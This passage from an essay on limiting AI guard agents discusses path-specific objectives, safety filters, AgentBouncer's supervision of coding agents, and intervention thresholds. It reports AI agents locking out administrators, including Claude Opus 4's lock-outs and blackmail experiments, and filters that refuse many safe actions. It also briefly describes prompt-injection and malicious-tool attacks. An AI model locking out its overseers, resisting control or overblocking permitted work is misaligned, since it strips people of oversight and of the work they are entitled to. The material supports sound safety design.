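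In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1 point. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the value of each plan as if the person were still on the path. The short way is then worth nothing because the person blocks it, so the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long way.

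More generally, let Z be the protected part of the world and Z₀ the state Z would have been in if the agent had taken some default action. The agent chooses the action that would earn the most reward if Z were held at Z₀. This is a *path-specific objective*, because it counts only the effects that reach the reward without passing through Z.

For a guard, Z could be the administrator's ability to log in and switch the guard off. In the earlier calculation, locking out an administrator took 50 units off the guard's score but raised the total over a long enough horizon. If the score is calculated as if the administrator still has access, the lock-out prevents no losses and still takes off 50 units, however far ahead the guard looks.

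On the ranch, the owner could mark the number of living predators as off limits. The agent would then expect 20 losses if it used dogs and fences, and 60 if it used either kind of killing or did nothing. It would have no reason to kill even a confirmed offender, which would be too strict for an owner who couldn't use dogs or fences. The method works better for parties the guard should never disable, such as its supervisors, than for the attackers it is supposed to stop.

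The agent also has no incentive to be careful with Z. In another version of the ice-cream test, the agent took a random action 10% of the time. This sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, and the agent then used the short path. A ranch agent scored this way wouldn't poison coyotes to protect sheep, but if it put out poison for rats, it wouldn't take into account any coyotes the poison killed.

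Farquhar and colleagues therefore call a state *stable* if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and say their method is safe only for stable states. They tested an unstable state, users' tastes, in a simulation of a system that recommends articles. Users became more interested in whatever topics the system showed them. When the system got no credit for changing their tastes, those tastes drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy. They still drifted, though, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. An administrator's login is probably more stable than users' tastes, since a guard is unlikely to disable it by accident.

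Designers also have to estimate what Z would have been without the agent's interference. Over more than one step, they generally can't learn this from experiments alone, so they need a simulation or further assumptions. The estimate is easier to make for a login than for a wild population.

### Shields and safety filters

A *safety filter* leaves the agent's goal alone and checks its actions instead. *Shield* is another name for much the same thing. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines it as an automatic mechanism that monitors a system and modifies its intended actions when it detects a risk. The least restrictive kind intervenes only at the last moment when it can still prevent harm. In the notation of *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026), the action is

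- the agent's own choice if V > 0,
- the safest available action if V = 0.

V is the remaining safety margin. While V is positive, the system is not yet at risk, and the filter does not restrict the agent's actions. When V reaches zero, further delay could make harm unavoidable, so the filter takes control until V is positive again.

Suppose a guard dog needs 20 seconds to get between a coyote and the flock, and reacts only when waiting longer would let the coyote get there first. If a coyote can run 10 metres a second, the dog can ignore it until it comes within 200 metres. If the designer assumes a coyote can run 15 metres a second, the dog has to react at 300 metres, and the area in which it chases coyotes is 2.25 times as large. If the designer also assumes that the dog's information about the coyote's position is 20 seconds old, the distance doubles to 600 metres and the area is nine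 times the original. Both assumptions are cautious and reasonable, but together they make the dog chase many coyotes that were only passing.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measured this effect of delay. His shields allow an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards whatever its surroundings do. In a gridworld, a robot collected treasures while a child chased it, and the shield had to prevent any collision. With up-to-date information, the shield intervened 117 times in 2,000 steps, and the robot collected 50 treasures. When the information was three steps old, the shield had to keep the robot away from everywhere the child might have gone, so it intervened 182 times and the robot collected 30.

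A filter also becomes too restrictive if it can't tell safe actions from dangerous ones. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove a simple version of this. If a filter makes one decision for each group of similar situations and actions, and must let no dangerous action through, it has to refuse every action in any group that contains a dangerous one, including the safe ones. The problem of offenders and threat classes is similar, because a hunter who can't tell coyotes apart and must not miss an offender has to shoot them all.

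They tested filters on a simulated ball rolling through a maze with a movable block in it. One filter used the ball planner's internal picture, which left out the block. Another used a separate picture trained only to predict danger. The table shows how many safe actions each filter refused for each share of dangerous actions the researchers were willing to let through.

| Dangerous actions allowed through | Safe actions refused, planner's picture | Safe actions refused, separate safety picture |
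|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

Both filters refused more actions when they were set to miss fewer dangers, but the one with better information refused far fewer safe actions at the strict settings. At the 2% setting, the ball reached 72% of its reachable goals with the better filter, the same as with no filter, and 39% with the other, which couldn't represent the block. That filter also let through 15% of the dangers the block caused, compared with 3% for the better one. These results come from one maze, but they suggest that spending money on identifying attackers can reduce both missed attacks and wrongful refusals.

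A better search for safe plans can also reduce interventions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares two filters that let an agent proceed only if a backup plan can still keep it safe. One checks whether the backup would work if it took over after the next step. The other, called gatekeeper, also checks later takeover times. Gatekeeper therefore lets the agent proceed in every situation where the first filter does, and sometimes in others, under the same safety assumptions.

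A mathematical proof can show whether a filter follows its rules. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a safety monitor for robots working beside people always chooses the least restrictive action its policy permits. But the designers write the policy and rank the actions by severity. If they ranked poisoning as milder than fencing, a monitor could choose poison and the proof would still hold.

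### Limits on what the agent may do

Designers can also limit the agent's authority directly, whatever its goal and however well it predicts danger. They can name the specific targets it may act against, a limit that would have ruled out most of the coyote campaign. The wording has to be firmer than in the Leopold Report, which recommended only that control "preferably" target troublesome individuals. On a network, designers could let the agent block a particular account or device but not everyone in a country. Attackers can easily change accounts, so the permission may have to cover any account that shows a specified pattern of behaviour. If that pattern is too loose, it can become a threat class that includes harmless accounts.

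The agent should therefore need evidence of an offence, in a form that people have agreed on beforehand. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) shows how a defence can weigh such evidence case by case. The system supervises AI agents that write software. It intercepts a program's requests to delete a file, read a password or contact another computer, and sends many of them to a language model for a decision. The model assesses how necessary each request is for the agent's task and how safe it is. The less necessary a request seems, the more confident the model must be that it's safe.

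Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks, such as hidden instructions and tools that secretly did damage. Without supervision, 99.4% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 10.6% under AgentBouncer. In runs without attacks, the agent solved 73% of its tasks, about the same as without supervision, and only 0.25% of its harmless tool calls failed. A rival defence stopped a similar share of attacks but left the agent able to complete only about 1% of its tasks, which is comparable to killing every predator in range. In one example, a rival filter refused 31 of 39 harmless tool calls, and the attack failed only because the agent never reached the dangerous call.

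Designers can also limit an agent by requiring it to try reversible actions first. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, includes a template for comparing eight responses to a risky step, ranging from allowing it, through warning, narrowing its scope and asking for approval, to blocking it or escalating the matter. The template selects the least burdensome response that still prevents the harm. Designers can use it to mark an agent down for blocking an action when narrowing its scope would have been enough. The comparison depends on an honest estimate of the burden on everyone affected, including the people the agent interrupts.

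Permission should also expire, as it did under the Mexican wolf memo. An AI guard's blocks could lapse after a day unless a person renews them. A monthly cap on total blocks would avoid the problem with Washington's wolf permits, which officials could keep issuing.

Human approval is useful only if the right person gives it. Natalie approved Ash's email reset, but she had nothing to lose from it. The approver of a drastic action should answer to the people it could harm. Approval also works best for a small number of serious actions, because an approver who receives hundreds of requests an hour has little time to consider each one.

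Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution to train its Claude models to be similarly cautious about their own judgement. If Claude thinks it should depart from the wishes of the people it works for, it should prefer a mild response, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, to drastic action on its own. One reason is that Claude often knows only part of the situation, and someone may be deceiving it to provoke an intervention. This guidance addresses behaviour like Claude Opus 4's lock-outs. But the blackmail experiments showed that a written principle is weaker than a technical restriction, so an agent that must never lock out its administrator should not have permission to do so.

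Finally, someone outside the programme should check whether the interventions are necessary, a check that predator control lacked for decades. With software, an evaluator can test this directly. Suppose a guard flags 1,000 connections a week as suspicious. The evaluator picks 100 at random, leaves them open and watches them closely. If two turn out to be attacks, about 98% of the guard's blocks affect harmless users. The test is reasonable only where one successful attack would do little damage, but that is true of many of a guard's routine decisions.

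### When waiting is worse

All of these limits can make a defender too slow. In one of Joos and Pradel's tests, a tool described as a code checker also deleted a system file containing password data. A rival defence classified the deletion as malicious and killed the program responsible, but the file was already gone. A defender that needed proof of an offence before responding would also have acted too late.

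*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes the general argument that detecting and reversing mistakes does nothing against irreversible harm, and that only prevention helps. Its proof assumes that review can't intercept the irreversible action. That is true of a defence that reacts afterwards, but AgentBouncer reviews a deletion before it takes effect, and it stopped about nine in ten attacks. The argument is therefore stronger against late responses than against asking for evidence. It still matters for the attacks AgentBouncer missed and for any harm that occurs before a reviewer can stop it.

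Waiting can also lead to more intervention in total. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, simulated a drone that had to avoid two obstacles. A standard safety filter made the smallest possible correction at each step, and sometimes had to make much larger ones later. A filter that learned to predict those later corrections made some gentle ones early, and cut the total by about half over 100 starting positions. These corrections affected only the drone's own flight, whereas a guard that acts early against other people burdens them, including some who have done nothing wrong.

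How early a guard should act depends on how much harm a mistaken response would do. Let p be the probability that an attack is real, V the damage if it is real and nobody responds, and C the harm of responding to a false alarm. If a response would stop the attack, it is worthwhile when pV is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + V).

Suppose an attack would do 1,000 units of damage, isolating a computer for an hour by mistake would do 10, and wiping it by mistake would do 500. Isolation is then worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1%, but wiping only if it is above 33%. An agent can therefore act quickly on weak evidence if its action is easy to undo, and wait for a person before doing anything worse. If every alarm were only just above the 1% threshold, about 99 isolations in 100 would be mistakes, so the agent also needs a cap on how many people it may interrupt.

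Some attacks would succeed before even a quick isolation took effect, so for these it is better to make the harm impossible in advance. Nagaraj and Lee favour removing a dangerous capability outright over relying on monitoring to catch its misuse. For example, a company can keep a backup that no agent has permission to delete. Like the fence on the ranch, this is preemptive. It works against attackers nobody has identified, and the guard does not have to eliminate any of them.
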